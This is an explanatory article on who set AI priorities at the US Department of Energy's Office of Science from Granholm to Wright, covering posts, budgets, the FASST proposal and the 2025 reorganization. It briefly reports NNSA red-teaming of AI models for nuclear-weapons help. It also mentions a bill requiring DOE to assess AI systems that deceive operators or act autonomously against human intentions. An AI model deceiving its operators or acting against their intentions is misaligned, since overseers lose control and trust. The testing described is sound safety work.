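# Leadership and AI strategy at the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, from Granholm to Wright

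## Who sets AI priorities at the Office of Science

The Office of Science, part of the US Department of Energy (DOE), is the largest federal funder of basic research in the physical sciences. It supports nearly 28,000 researchers, oversees ten of DOE's 17 national laboratories and pays for 28 large facilities, including X-ray sources, particle colliders and supercomputers. These 28 facilities have nearly 43,000 users. Harriet Kung, the career official in charge of the office's research programs, gave these figures to its outside advisers in March 2026 (Kung 2026, *Office of Science Update*).

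The office became involved in artificial intelligence through its supercomputers. Under Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, who served President Biden from 2021 to January 2025, DOE proposed a large AI initiative called FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology). Under Chris Wright, President Trump's Secretary since February 2025, it launched another, the Genesis Mission. The political appointees changed between the two initiatives, but most of the career officials who run the computing program were already there, and Congress kept the office's budget almost flat. How much the new leaders could change therefore depends on which decisions the holder of each post can make.

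### The chain of command

The chain of command from the Secretary of Energy to the department's computing program has five posts. The President nominates, and the Senate confirms, the Secretary, the Under Secretary for Science and the Director of the Office of Science. These political appointees normally leave with the President who chose them. Below them, the Deputy Director for Science Programs and the associate director for Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) are career civil servants, who stay on when a new President takes office. ASCR funds supercomputers, applied mathematics and computer science.

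The Secretary runs the whole department, including the nuclear weapons stockpile, so AI is one of many demands on the Secretary's attention. The Secretary influences priorities most through the annual budget request to Congress, but shares control of it with the White House. In September 2026 the Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for university, industry and laboratory scientists, asked for at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal 2028. Its co-chairs, Cogliani and Walter (2026), addressed their letter to Wright, Russ Vought of the Office of Management and Budget, and Michael Kratsios of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. They based part of their argument on a White House memo on research priorities that guides the request. Congress decides the final funding and can ignore the request.

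The Under Secretary for Science (under Granholm, "for Science and Innovation") is the department's principal adviser on science and technology, according to the official biography published with *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* (2025). The under secretary is responsible for the Office of Science, several smaller offices and, by the count in DOE's *Office of the Under Secretary for Science*, 13 of the 17 laboratories. *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization* (McKenzie 2025) reported that the post also covered nuclear, fossil and renewable energy research until a reorganization in November 2025. The same reorganization gave the under secretary a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, separate from the Office of Science. The administration requested $1.2 billion for the new office in fiscal 2027, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for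 Genesis Mission*, an analysis by IFP, a Washington think tank. That is more than ASCR's entire budget. Political officials who want a different AI program can thus try to create one outside the Office of Science, if Congress agrees to fund it.

The director has authority over the whole Office of Science, including its internal structure. In April 2023, then-director Asmeret Asefaw Berhe abolished the office's top civil service job, the principal deputy director, and split its duties between Kung, as deputy for science programs, and Juston Fontaine, as deputy for operations. The change made them the office's highest-ranking civil servants, as Thomas (2023) noted in *DOE Office of Science Reorganizes Management Structure*.

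Kung's job has more to do with AI than its title suggests. Under a 2009 description, DOE Office of Science's *Deputy Director for Science Programs*, the deputy formulated and defended the office's budget request and oversaw the six research programs. A 2017 statement, DOE Office of Science's *Mission & Functions*, added independent assessment of proposed projects and facilities. Both predate the 2023 reorganization, which enlarged the job. The oversight of all six programs matters because AI research has spread well beyond ASCR. Kung's examples in March 2026 included a foundation model (a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) for fusion energy, built with the chipmaker Nvidia, and a system that finds faults in data at nuclear physics experiments within minutes, where people took hours. Kung has authority over the fusion and nuclear physics programs, while the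 head of ASCR does not.

Within ASCR, the associate director manages the research portfolio, the computing centers and the network that connects the laboratories. Broad aims turn into calls for proposals at this level. Ceren Susut led ASCR from 2023. She had earlier planned, budgeted and launched rounds of SciDAC, a long-running program that pairs computer scientists with researchers in other fields, according to the DOE Office of Science's *New Associate Director for Advanced Scientific Computing Research* (2023).

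Buying a supercomputer takes more people and more time. ASCR plans the machine with a laboratory, the deputy's office assesses the project, the budget request has to include it, and Congress has to pay for it, usually over several years. The DOE Office of Science (2026) presented a schedule in March that runs to 2033. It includes the successors to today's machines, Discovery at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Doudna at the computing center in Berkeley, and a sixth year of operation for Frontier, Oak Ridge's present machine. An associate director who takes over ASCR therefore spends the first years running computers that someone else planned. The leadership ordinarily cannot give the machines to a favored project either, because peer review of research proposals determines who gets time at the office's user facilities. Use is free for work that scientists publish openly.

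### The size of the budget

Congress gave the Office of Science $8.24 billion in fiscal 2024, the same amount in 2025, and $8.25 billion in 2026, plus $150 million that year from the 2021 infrastructure law. ASCR received $1.016 billion, $1.036 billion and $1.116 billion in those three years. By Kung's figures, ASCR's share of the regular budget rose from 12.3% to 13.5%.

The office's total budget grew by only $10 million over the two years, but ASCR gained $100 million. Basic Energy Sciences, the largest program, which covers chemistry and materials, lost $97 million, and biological and environmental research lost $46 million. Four-fifths of ASCR's gain came in fiscal 2026, the second budget that Congress completed with Wright in office. This small shift toward computing is an imperfect measure of AI spending, because ASCR also funds ordinary simulation, mathematics and networks, and the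 other programs spend some of their own money on AI.

### Who held the posts

| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Energy | Jennifer Granholm | 2021 to January 2025 |
| | Chris Wright | Since 3 February 2025 |
| Under Secretary for Science | Geraldine Richmond | November 2021 to January 2025 |
| | Darío Gil | Confirmed 18 September 2025 |
| Director, Office of Science | Asmeret Asefaw Berhe | May 2022 to March 2024 |
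| | Harriet Kung (acting) | From 28 March 2024; title no longer in use by March 2026 |
| | Vacant | No confirmed director since March 2024 |
| Deputy Director for Science Programs | Harriet Kung | Since 12 April 2020 |
| Associate director, ASCR | Barbara Helland | Retired 15 January 2023 |
| | Ceren Susut | Acting from 26 January 2023; appointed 10 September 2023 |
| | Hal Finkel | Acting by 19 November 2025; appointed 23 April 2026 |

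The Senate confirmed Wright 59 to 38, and Gil 51 to 47 in a single vote on a group of nominees, according to *Department of Energy*, an American Institute of Physics page that tracks the department's leaders. Gil, a former head of research at IBM, was still in the job on 20 November 2026, when Zhang (2026) published an interview with him, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

For about eight months of 2025, between Richmond's departure and Gil's confirmation, no Senate-confirmed official held either the Under Secretary's post or the director's. Kung was the one constant, having become deputy director in the first Trump administration, stayed through all of Biden's and remained in Trump's second.

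### The empty director's office

Kung became acting director when Berhe left, according to AIP's *Harriet Kung*, and the Senate has not confirmed a director since. In January 2026, DOE Office of Science's *Leadership* still listed her as both acting director and deputy director, but by her March briefing she was using only the deputy title. An organization chart dated 9 August (DOE Office of Science, 2026) shows the director's post as vacant and Kung as Deputy Director for Science Programs. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act limits how long anyone may serve as the acting holder of a Senate-confirmed post, which may be why she no longer has the acting title. AIP's list of 2026 nominations includes several for other science and energy posts but none for director of the Office of Science.

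The director's job has had long vacancies under both Trump and Biden. Steve Binkley, a career official, served as acting director for the first two years of Trump's first term and again for more than a year under Biden, until Berhe arrived. Thomas (2023), in *Leadership Turning Over Across DOE Science Office and National Labs*, described extended vacancies as increasingly common. The current vacancy is unusual because it coincides with a large AI effort.

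Some of the director's work has moved to officials above the director, and some to officials below. In September 2023, Berhe, Kung and Fontaine signed the notice of Susut's appointment to lead ASCR. Kung alone signed the notice for Susut's successor in 2026. In March 2026, Kung and Fontaine, again without a director, sent staff the plan to realign the office's programs. *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science* (McKenzie, 2026) covers the plan.

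Strategy has moved the other way. The office now has one advisory committee instead of six, and its charter provides for advice to both the Under Secretary and the director. Because the office had no director, Gil (2026) set out the committee's work in a letter of 26 March to its chair, Persis Drell. He told Drell to expect formal assignments on new facilities for the next ten years, on the Genesis Mission and on quantum information science. DOE Office of Science's *Charges to the Office of Science Advisory Committee* lists four more, later assignments. One is to recommend, by March 2027, how the office could lead in open foundation models for science. The committee can only advise, but choosing its questions is a way of setting priorities, and a political appointee one level above the office now makes that choice.

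### The handover at ASCR

Hal Finkel was appointed associate director of ASCR on 23 April 2026. He must have become acting head between 29 May 2025, when the DOE Office of Science (2025) issued a chart with Susut still in the job, and 19 November, when the DOE Office of Science (2025) issued one listing Finkel as acting head. Kung's notice welcoming Finkel seems at first to conflict with these dates, because it says he had most recently been acting head after Susut's appointment to the Office of the Deputy Director for Science Programs "last month", which would be March 2026.

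Both accounts can be true if Susut formally kept the post until March 2026 while Finkel did the work. AIP's *Ceren Susut* supports this reading, since it still listed her as associate director that month, though AIP may have been slow to update the page. It is unclear what she did in the meantime, but she later joined Kung's office. She is not on the August 2026 chart, but that chart covers only the heads of units and a handful of other staff, so her absence is weak evidence that she has left. Gil was confirmed during the period in which Finkel took over, so it is also unclear whether he had any part in the change.

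Susut and Finkel had similar careers at ASCR. Susut had worked there for 12 years when she became its head, first as a program manager and then as director of its research and partnerships division. Finkel arrived as a program manager in October 2020, during Trump's first term, and later ran the same division. Before joining ASCR, he spent nearly ten years at Argonne National Laboratory, where his team worked on compilers, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. He became the Office of Science's lead for the Genesis Mission while still acting head of ASCR, according to the University of Maryland's *Hal Finkel*. Finkel was the insider next in line, so the administration is unlikely to have chosen him to break with ASCR's past.

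### What Helland left behind

Barbara Helland retired on 15 January 2023, according to insideHPC's *Call for Nominations to Replace ASCR's Barb Helland* (2023). Binkley left the same month, and the heads of the fusion, biology and high energy physics programs had all retired during 2022. House Republicans wrote to Granholm of an "unprecedented exodus" and blamed the Biden administration's preference for applied research. Berhe answered that these were retirements and that experienced staff were carrying on. Thomas found no sign that the departures had a single cause.

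Helland's successors inherited the exascale program, DOE's effort to build computers that perform at least a billion billion calculations a second and to write software that could use them. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, passed that mark in May 2022, and Aurora, at Argonne near Chicago, did so two years later. Finkel (2026), in *Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR)*, listed the "world's first exascale computers" first among the things that ASCR had pioneered.

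DOE built these machines mainly to simulate fusion plasmas, new materials and the climate. But both do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors, the kind of chip companies use to train large AI models, because simulation and training each involve enormous numbers of small calculations that a computer can do at the same time. Few organizations outside the largest technology companies had comparable machines, or staff who knew how to keep tens of thousands of processors working on one problem. DOE's laboratories also had data from their own experiments, much of which no company could collect for itself.

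The case had two weaknesses. Frontier and Aurora serve many research groups at once, whereas a company can give a whole cluster to one model for months. Exascale machines also become outdated, so a lead in hardware lasts only as long as Congress keeps paying for new ones.

Susut began making the case for AI while still acting head. She led the consultation among scientists behind *AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, a May 2023 report on how DOE's particular strengths could advance AI. The notice of her appointment that September called the report a "vision and blueprint" for the department. At the time, the laboratories' biggest computing project was ending, and they needed another. *Ceren Susut to Lead DOE Advanced Computing Program* (Taylor, 2023) reported that advocates at the laboratories hoped the next steps would include a major AI initiative.

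## The FASST proposal under Granholm, 2022 to January 2025

### The laboratories' plan

FASST grew out of a proposal from the national laboratories, which began working on it before ChatGPT came out. In the summer of 2022 they held workshops under the guidance of the Office of Science and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. An earlier round in 2019 had surveyed the fields where machine learning could help the department. Well over a thousand researchers attended the two rounds. *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, 2023) reported the results that May. Its six lead authors came from six different laboratories. Susut led the consultation for DOE.

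The report described six ways of using AI. Scientists could train a fast "surrogate" model to imitate a slow simulation, or train a foundation model on the scientific literature to suggest hypotheses. They could also specify a property and have a model work backward to a material that has it. AI could help control complex engineered systems, run robotic laboratories and write scientific software. About a dozen published surrogates had already sped up calculations 10,000 to 100,000 times, according to the *Meeting Minutes* (2023) from the June 2023 meeting of the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC), ASCR's panel of outside advisers.

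Carter and colleagues argued that DOE urgently needed a "major and transformational initiative in AI". Much of the progress was coming from companies, whose goals only partly matched DOE's and which were hiring away the laboratories' computer scientists. Carter and colleagues had a stake in this argument, since their own laboratories stood to receive much of the money. They were also short of time, because the exascale project, which a little more than 800 laboratory staff worked on, was due to end in December 2023.

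Rick Stevens, who ran computing research at Argonne and was one of the six authors, presented the plan to the committee at the June meeting. It was then called STRIDES, for Secure, Trustworthy, Reliable artificial Intelligence for Discovery, Energy, and Security. Stevens said it could be several times the size of the exascale project and take on some of that project's staff. He had already used the same slides to brief people in Congress, and he expected, optimistically, that funding would come that year or the next.

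Others at the meeting gave reasons for doubt. Roscoe Giles of Boston University recalled that a 2010 report on exascale computing had not changed budgets until 2017. Berhe pointed out that a new law capped federal spending far below what the office had requested.

### The executive order and the new office

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, gave DOE a formal role. *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), a set of department slides for another advisory committee, lists DOE's duties. To promote AI, DOE had to train new researchers, find uses for AI in energy, and offer tools and models for science. To address AI's dangers, it had to open its testbeds, where researchers can try out hardware, software and models, and evaluate whether models could help someone create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats.

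The NNSA carried out some of this testing by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model give dangerous help. DOE was an obvious choice for the nuclear part because judging an answer about weapons design can take classified knowledge that few companies have. The order provided no new money, so DOE had to do all this work within its existing budget.

Biden also told DOE to set up an office to coordinate AI and other new technologies across its programs and laboratories. The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies opened in December 2023 under Helena Fu, and covered AI, biotechnology, quantum science and microelectronics. Fu told the computing advisers in September 2024 that the office still had no budget of its own, according to ASCAC's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2024). She could not pay for research or order a laboratory to do it. She described the office as small and said its job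 was to draw attention to work that crossed the department's internal boundaries. It arranged for other agencies to use DOE's expertise, worked with the US AI Safety Institute on testing, and helped the laboratories plan for FASST.

### What FASST would have built

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exhibition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", as Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* reported. DOE published a roadmap on 16 July. It planned four kinds of work:

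- **Data.** DOE would turn its scientific data, both open and classified, into a form that developers could use to train models. This was a large job in itself. Stevens had told the advisers in 2023 that DOE had no coherent way of handling data across its programs.
- **Computers.** DOE and its suppliers would build more energy-efficient supercomputers for AI, along with faster networks and storage.
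- **Models.** The laboratories would train foundation models for science. They would also study how large models behave, so that they could predict and manage abilities that nobody had planned. Most of FASST's safety research belonged here.
- **Applications.** Researchers would adapt the models to particular problems, such as batteries, cancer drugs, the electric grid and the nuclear stockpile. Some models would direct robotic laboratories, whose results would then help train better models.

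The roadmap covered aims in much more detail than quantities. On 29 May, Stevens gave figures in what he called a "sketch of a plan" for the computing advisers, which AIP's FYI reported in *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024). He listed 11 examples of foundation models, from particle physics to the electric grid. He estimated that each would need about 100 people to develop and evaluate it, and that DOE would need some 2,000 more staff in all. The 11 models account for about 1,100 of them, and the rest would presumably have worked on data, computing and support.

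Training the models could "completely consume" Frontier and Aurora, so DOE would have had to buy more supercomputers or turn away researchers in other fields. Stevens also wanted enough capacity for about 200,000 researchers to use the finished models every day. He based this number on the laboratories' staff and outside users, but it looks high. The laboratories employ a little over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and the office has nearly 43,000 facility users, which adds up to less than half of his total.

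Stevens did not say how much FASST would cost, only that it would fit within the $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research that a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer had proposed that month.

### Whether companies would have done it anyway

Part of the case for public funding was that companies would not do the work themselves. "The private sector is not going to do the lifting for science," Stevens told the advisers. He said companies had shown interest but could not afford to train their models on the enormous amounts of data DOE produces. Fu made a narrower claim, telling Axios that FASST would address problems that companies would not or could not invest in, including national security.

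Stevens's version was already doubtful when he made it. In November 2023, Google DeepMind had published GNoME, a model that identified some 380,000 new crystals as likely to be stable. On 8 May 2024, the day after Turk's announcement, DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to drugs, DNA and other molecules. Microsoft had worked with DOE on a battery material that uses 70% less lithium. Cost was not an absolute barrier either, since the largest technology companies each spent tens of billions of dollars on data centers and equipment in 2024. Companies' general-purpose models have since done research-level work in mathematics and physics, although Turk and Fu had expected science to need specialized models.

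But these successes also depended on public science. GNoME learned from the Materials Project, a database at Berkeley that the Office of Science funds, and AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that DOE helps support. In September 2024, Fu acknowledged that companies' models were getting better at scientific reasoning, but argued that the models would always need new kinds of data, which DOE's facilities and staff could provide.

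The claim is therefore strongest for producing data, for classified work and for fields with no obvious market, such as particle physics. It is much weaker as a reason for DOE to train its own large models in chemistry or biology, where companies expect to sell the results. FASST included both kinds of work, and its backers asked Congress to fund them together.

### Who drove it

Stevens and the other laboratory managers supplied the idea and most of the detail. Turk and Fu turned it into a departmental initiative and promoted it. Granholm had a smaller public role. In the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she said that FASST built on DOE's role as steward of the country's supercomputers and laboratories.

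Berhe left office about six weeks before the announcement. She had supported the general aim, and told the computing advisers in June 2023 that explainable and trustworthy AI was the "next grand challenge" after exascale. Her fullest public account of her AI priorities is in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2024), an interview from her last days in the job. She wanted more efficient chips and algorithms, and hoped to use the exascale computers to design and check the algorithms. She also wanted high-quality data, which she thought was essential for building trustworthy models. She said energy was the major challenge ahead, perhaps because the interviewer had asked about AI's demand for electricity.

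Earlier in the interview, Berhe had listed her office's achievements, including the exascale machines and an integrated research infrastructure, a plan to connect DOE's instruments, data and computers so that scientists can use them together. She did not list an AI program. Efficient computing and trustworthy data still became central to FASST, and her departure did not visibly change the plan.

For Susut, who ran ASCR, AI was one demand among several. In *Balancing Priorities in a Very Fast-Moving Field*, a talk on 9 April, Susut (2024) named five trends to which ASCR's research had to respond: "Frontier AI & data", simulation, new kinds of energy-efficient computing, increasingly complex software, and the links between experiments and supercomputers. ASCR also had to plan a new data facility and train graduate students. Susut used the slogan "Exascale Today Enables the AI of Tomorrow" to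 present AI as a result of ASCR's older work.

ASCR's spending fits her description. In fiscal 2024 it received more than 500 preliminary applications for AI research funding and chose 11 projects, worth $67 million over three years, on topics such as foundation models, privacy and energy-efficient algorithms. In the same year it committed $65 million over five years to a single quantum computing program. When an adviser asked in September about plans for 2025, Finkel, then head of ASCR's research division, said he expected major investments in quantum technologies. He called AI critical too, but said the budget was uncertain.

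There is little public record of what Richmond, the Under Secretary, did about AI. ASCAC's (2024) agenda for its May meeting allotted five minutes to her remarks and 45 to Stevens's update on FASST. In a recorded message to the advisers in September, she praised ASCR's new AI awards, said that DOE should develop AI sustainably and responsibly, and mentioned that the department was asking for public comments on FASST. She may have done more in private, but none of this suggests that she shaped the plan. Kung told the same meeting that FASST was an important opportunity for ASCR to lead on AI.

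### The money

DOE requested $455 million for AI in fiscal 2025, 53% more than it had spent in 2023. Of this, $259 million was for the Office of Science, $93 million more than in 2024. The administration had requested the money for AI work across the department before Turk announced FASST. It was also a small amount for a plan with 2,000 new staff and additional supercomputers. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist at the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. A former congressional staff member said the laboratories had discussed support on that scale in 2023.

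Senators Joe Manchin, an independent from West Virginia, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, proposed a sum between these figures. Their Department of Energy AI Act, introduced on 10 July 2024, six days before the roadmap, would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. The annual sum was more than twice ASCR's budget, though other parts of DOE would have shared it.

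The *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have written FASST into law. It would have required DOE to set up at least eight AI centers at the laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year, and to hire and train at least 500 researchers. It would also have established Fu's office in statute and placed it under the Under Secretary.

The bill would also have required DOE to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems, including the risks that they help generate nuclear weapons information, deceive a human operator, or act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions. Putting this requirement in law would have protected DOE's testing work better than an executive order, which a new president can revoke.

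### What Congress did

The bill had a powerful sponsor in Manchin, who chaired the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, but he was about to retire. The committee's *Opening Statement* (2024) for a meeting on 26 September included his remarks on the bill. He delivered almost the same text on 19 November, which suggests that the committee had postponed its vote by nearly two months.

The bill no longer contained the $2.4 billion when the committee approved it. Manchin and Murkowski had themselves offered a replacement text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*. The version Manchin reported to the full Senate on 21 November kept FASST, the eight centers, the 500 researchers and the risk program, but it specified no amount of funding for any of them and dropped the $30 million minimum for each center.

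Manchin's concern about the national debt is the most likely reason the figure was removed. In the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation* (2024), he praised the AI bill but said he would not advance bills that cost money without savings to pay for them. He did not say which bills he meant. An authorization only permits spending, so removing the figure saved nothing directly, but it made the bill look cheaper.

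The change did not get the bill passed. In July, Axios' *Manchin's new AI research bill* (2024) had suggested that it might pass in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), lists the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on 21 November as its last step and shows no floor vote. The bill expired with that Congress on 3 January 2025. There is no sign that senators rejected it on its merits. It reached the calendar late in the session, among 75 measures that the committee had cleared on one day.

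Without the act, DOE could still do AI research under a program created by a law passed at the start of 2021. It lacked the money to do so on the scale of FASST, but could seek that money through the annual budget instead. For fiscal 2025, Senate appropriators proposed $100 million for FASST, on a separate budget line, and at least $160 million for AI across the Office of Science. They expected ASCR to take a leading role. The two amounts total almost exactly the $259 million the office had requested for AI, so the senators may mostly have been attaching FASST's name to money already in the request. According to Susut's summary, the House version included praise for DOE's AI strategy but no money for FASST.

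DOE meanwhile continued to plan, and on 12 September it asked companies, universities and the public how FASST should work. Its slides that month still described the initiative as "proposed". Responses were due by 11 November, six days after Donald Trump won the presidential election and ten weeks before Granholm's term ended.

The House and Senate never reconciled their versions of the budget. In March 2025, with Wright already in office, Congress passed a stopgap law for the rest of the fiscal year that kept most spending near the previous level, and the Senate's $100 million for FASST lapsed. ASCR received $116 million less than the Biden administration had requested.

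## New leaders and new offices in 2025

Chris Wright took office on 3 February 2025, after fourteen years at Liberty Energy, an oil and gas services company. He mentioned AI twice in his first-day letter to Department of Energy staff. He promised "huge innovations" in quantum computing, AI "and their inevitable convergence", and he suggested that small nuclear reactors could help power an economy driven by AI.

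Two days later Wright signed an order with nine instructions for the department, most of them about energy supply. He prioritized research on fossil fuels, advanced nuclear power, geothermal energy and hydropower. He also wanted "true technological breakthroughs" in fields such as fusion, high-performance computing, quantum computing and AI, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Acts to "Unleash Golden Era of American Energy Dominance"* (2025). The Office of Science already funded all four. Wright ordered a review of DOE's whole research portfolio, but he proposed no AI program and did not mention FASST.

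### Testing AI for dangerous abilities

President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, his first day in office. DOE no longer had to test whether AI models could help someone build weapons, but it could continue to do so. The revocation cut no funding, because the order had never provided any.

The NNSA continued its nuclear red-teaming of AI models. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), published that autumn, listed this work among recent achievements and described the NNSA's own foundation models as critical for judging the nuclear risks of companies' models.

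DOE's cybersecurity and emergency response office led a separate testbed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to check whether models were secure and reliable enough for uses such as running the electric grid, not whether they could help an attacker. The strategy's passages on national security describe no comparable testing for chemical or biological weapons, which Biden's order had also covered. That work may have stopped, or DOE may have left it out of a public document.

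The NNSA and the cybersecurity office are not part of the Office of Science, and the November 2025 reorganization left both largely unchanged. There is little public information about their testing in 2026, including how many models they examined and whether any company changed a model as a result.

### Two plans from before Gil's arrival

A small group of newcomers proposed the more ambitious of two AI plans from 2025, a "Scientific Superintelligence Lab". Their Department of Energy web page was titled *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*. Ritankar Das, a founder of AI companies, led the group as chief technology officer. His three colleagues had worked at companies including Waymo and DeepMind, and none of the four biographies mentioned a job at a national laboratory.

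They planned to pool data from all 17 laboratories, train open-source foundation models in fields where DOE had unique data, and work with leading AI companies. They also wanted to explore a robotic, or "self-driving", laboratory. Shared data, foundation models and robotic laboratories had all been part of FASST. The newcomers left out FASST's new supercomputers and its research on the risks of large models.

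The page is undated, but it probably dates from 2025, before November. Its unfinished contact section, headed "The Office of Placeholder", gives the address of the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, which DOE removed from its organization chart that month. The lab seems to have progressed no further. Das's office is missing from the strategy's list of offices working on AI and from the new offices that Nuclear News' *The DOE reorganization's impact on nuclear* (2025) found on the November chart.

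The other plan was the AI Strategy. Its cover is dated October 2025, but the file dates from 23 September, five days after the Senate confirmed Gil, so DOE's staff must have written most of it before he arrived. They set goals for computing, data, research, training, governance and the tracking of spending. The main obstacles they saw were uneven use of AI across the department, data that offices did not share, and old computer systems. Many of their examples were administrative, such as a tool for searching 120,000 documents from past environmental reviews.

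For science, the strategy proposed more robotic laboratories, a set of "grand challenges" and research that combined AI with supercomputers and quantum computers. It also included plans to prepare the laboratories' data for the American Science Cloud, a shared computing platform. Congress had assigned DOE this last task in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act that July. The name FASST had apparently gone out of use, since it is missing from the strategy's long list of acronyms. But one of FASST's central aims, making DOE's data usable for training AI, had become a legal duty while the posts of Under Secretary and director were both empty.

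### Darío Gil

Gil first came to the United States from Spain as an exchange student. He studied nanotechnology at MIT and spent 22 years in industry, where he rose to be the 12th director of IBM Research. He led work there on semiconductors, AI and quantum computing, according to *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (Gil, 2025). He also chaired the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, until he stepped down in anticipation of the DOE job.

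Gil appeared before senators on 10 April 2025 and gave quantum computing about as much attention as AI, according to the transcript, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Griffith and Gil Nominations* (2026). In 2016 his team at IBM had put the first quantum computer online for outsiders to use, and IBM had since built 80 more. These machines calculate with the quantum states of tiny physical systems and are prone to errors. Gil wanted the country to build a large, error-correcting one before 2030.

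He told the senators that AI was advancing faster than anything he had seen in his career and would make discoveries possible in years rather than decades. His main example was fusion, where he said researchers could use AI and supercomputers to model a complete system and "shave decades off development timelines". He summed up his approach as "bits + neurons + qubits", meaning conventional computers, AI and quantum computers working together.

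This was a change from FASST, which had been about AI alone, but less of a change for ASCR, which was already planning large quantum investments in 2024. Wright had predicted the "convergence" of AI and quantum computing two months before the hearing, so the idea was not Gil's alone.

Senator Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Gil to promise not to cut staff or research capacity for open science at the laboratories. Gil declared his "total commitment" to the importance of open science but made no promise about staff. He did promise to follow Congress's directions on spending.

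The committee approved Gil, but he then waited five months for a vote while Democrats slowed all of Trump's nominees. In September, Republicans changed the Senate's rules so it could confirm many nominees at once. Gil was one of nearly 50 confirmed together on 18 September by a vote of 51 to 47 (McKenzie, 2025, *Senate Confirms Slate of Stalled Science Nominees*). The vote split along party lines and gives almost no indication of what senators thought of Gil or his plans for AI.

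### The reorganization of 20 November

Heinrich heard at the April hearing that Wright was keeping Granholm's organization, "at least for now". Wright replaced it on 20 November, two months after Gil's confirmation. The table shows what happened to each office that Gil oversaw before the change or gained from it.

| Office | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Under Secretary for Science | No change |
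| Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | Did not exist | New, under the Under Secretary for Science |
| Fusion | Did not exist | New, under the Under Secretary for Science |
| Critical and Emerging Technologies | Under Secretary for Science | Same place, renamed Strategy and Technology Roadmaps |
| Technology Transitions | Secretary | Under Secretary for Science, renamed Technology Commercialization |
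| Nuclear Energy; Electricity; Arctic Energy | Under Secretary for Science | Under Secretary of Energy |
| Fossil Energy and Carbon Management | Under Secretary for Science | Mostly to a new hydrocarbons and geothermal office, under the Under Secretary of Energy |
| Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy | Under Secretary for Science | Mostly to a new critical minerals office, under the Secretary |

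Much of this had little to do with AI. The law lets a Secretary move programs between the two under secretaries, as Heinrich explained in April, and recent presidents' choices have followed party lines. The Obama and Biden administrations put science and applied energy under one official, while McKenzie noted that Trump's first administration had separated them, as his second did. The separation still mattered for AI because it left Gil in charge of research and new technologies.

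The new AI office was a clearer break. *DOE Releases Updated Agency Structure and Organization Chart* (McDonald, Hantson and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, described the office's job as leading and coordinating DOE's work on advanced supercomputers and AI. ASCR, inside the Office of Science, already did much of that. Only weeks earlier, in the AI Strategy, DOE's staff had defended having a board instead of a "dedicated, singular office" to oversee AI. They were writing about rules for using AI, not about who should run research programs, but the contrast suggests the new office was the political leaders' idea.

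The future of Fu's old emerging-technologies office was less clear. McDonald and McKenzie reported that DOE had renamed it. FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* suggested that the new AI office might take over some of its functions, and DOE did not answer FedScoop's questions.

### The dispute over the Office of Science

DOE announced all this in a two-paragraph press release, and scientists worried about what it left out. Adrian Cho reported in *Science* that they feared DOE would build the new offices from pieces of the Office of Science, leaving a smaller office with whatever research the White House did not favor. Robert Rosner, a former director of Argonne, saw a threat to the agreement, dating from the Second World War, that the federal government should lead in supporting science.

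A former senior manager of the Office of Science told Cho that the change might be "performative", a way of showing the White House that DOE shared its priorities. He doubted much would change in practice, but still thought the "marginalization of the Office of Science is real". In *Wright overhauls DOE, reflecting shift in US energy priorities* (Northey and Marshall, 2025), a DOE employee similarly saw little logic in the new names "beyond sending a message".

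In *New DOE Re-Organization Raises Uncertainty for American Science, Energy Innovation, and Affordability*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group, accepted that a separate fusion office might make sense because companies were starting to turn fusion research into power plants. The fusion industry had lobbied for a separate office. But FAS argued that AI and quantum computing did not belong in the same office. AI was already in wide use, while quantum computing still depended on basic research spread across several Office of Science programs. FAS warned that moving that research could damage it and push the technology to market too early. It also doubted that DOE had enough people for a reorganization after losing nearly a third of its workforce in a year.

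Gil answered the critics at a House Science Committee hearing on 10 December. He said basic research in fusion and quantum science would stay in the Office of Science, while the new offices would help companies build working quantum computers and fusion power plants. He called the two kinds of work "complementary". Success in basic science had given DOE "the opportunity now to create an industry", according to Zhang (2025), in *House Science Committee Questions DOE Science Chief About Agency Reorganization*. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked for the number of staff in each office before and after the reorganization, to make sure the new offices did not exist only on an organization chart.

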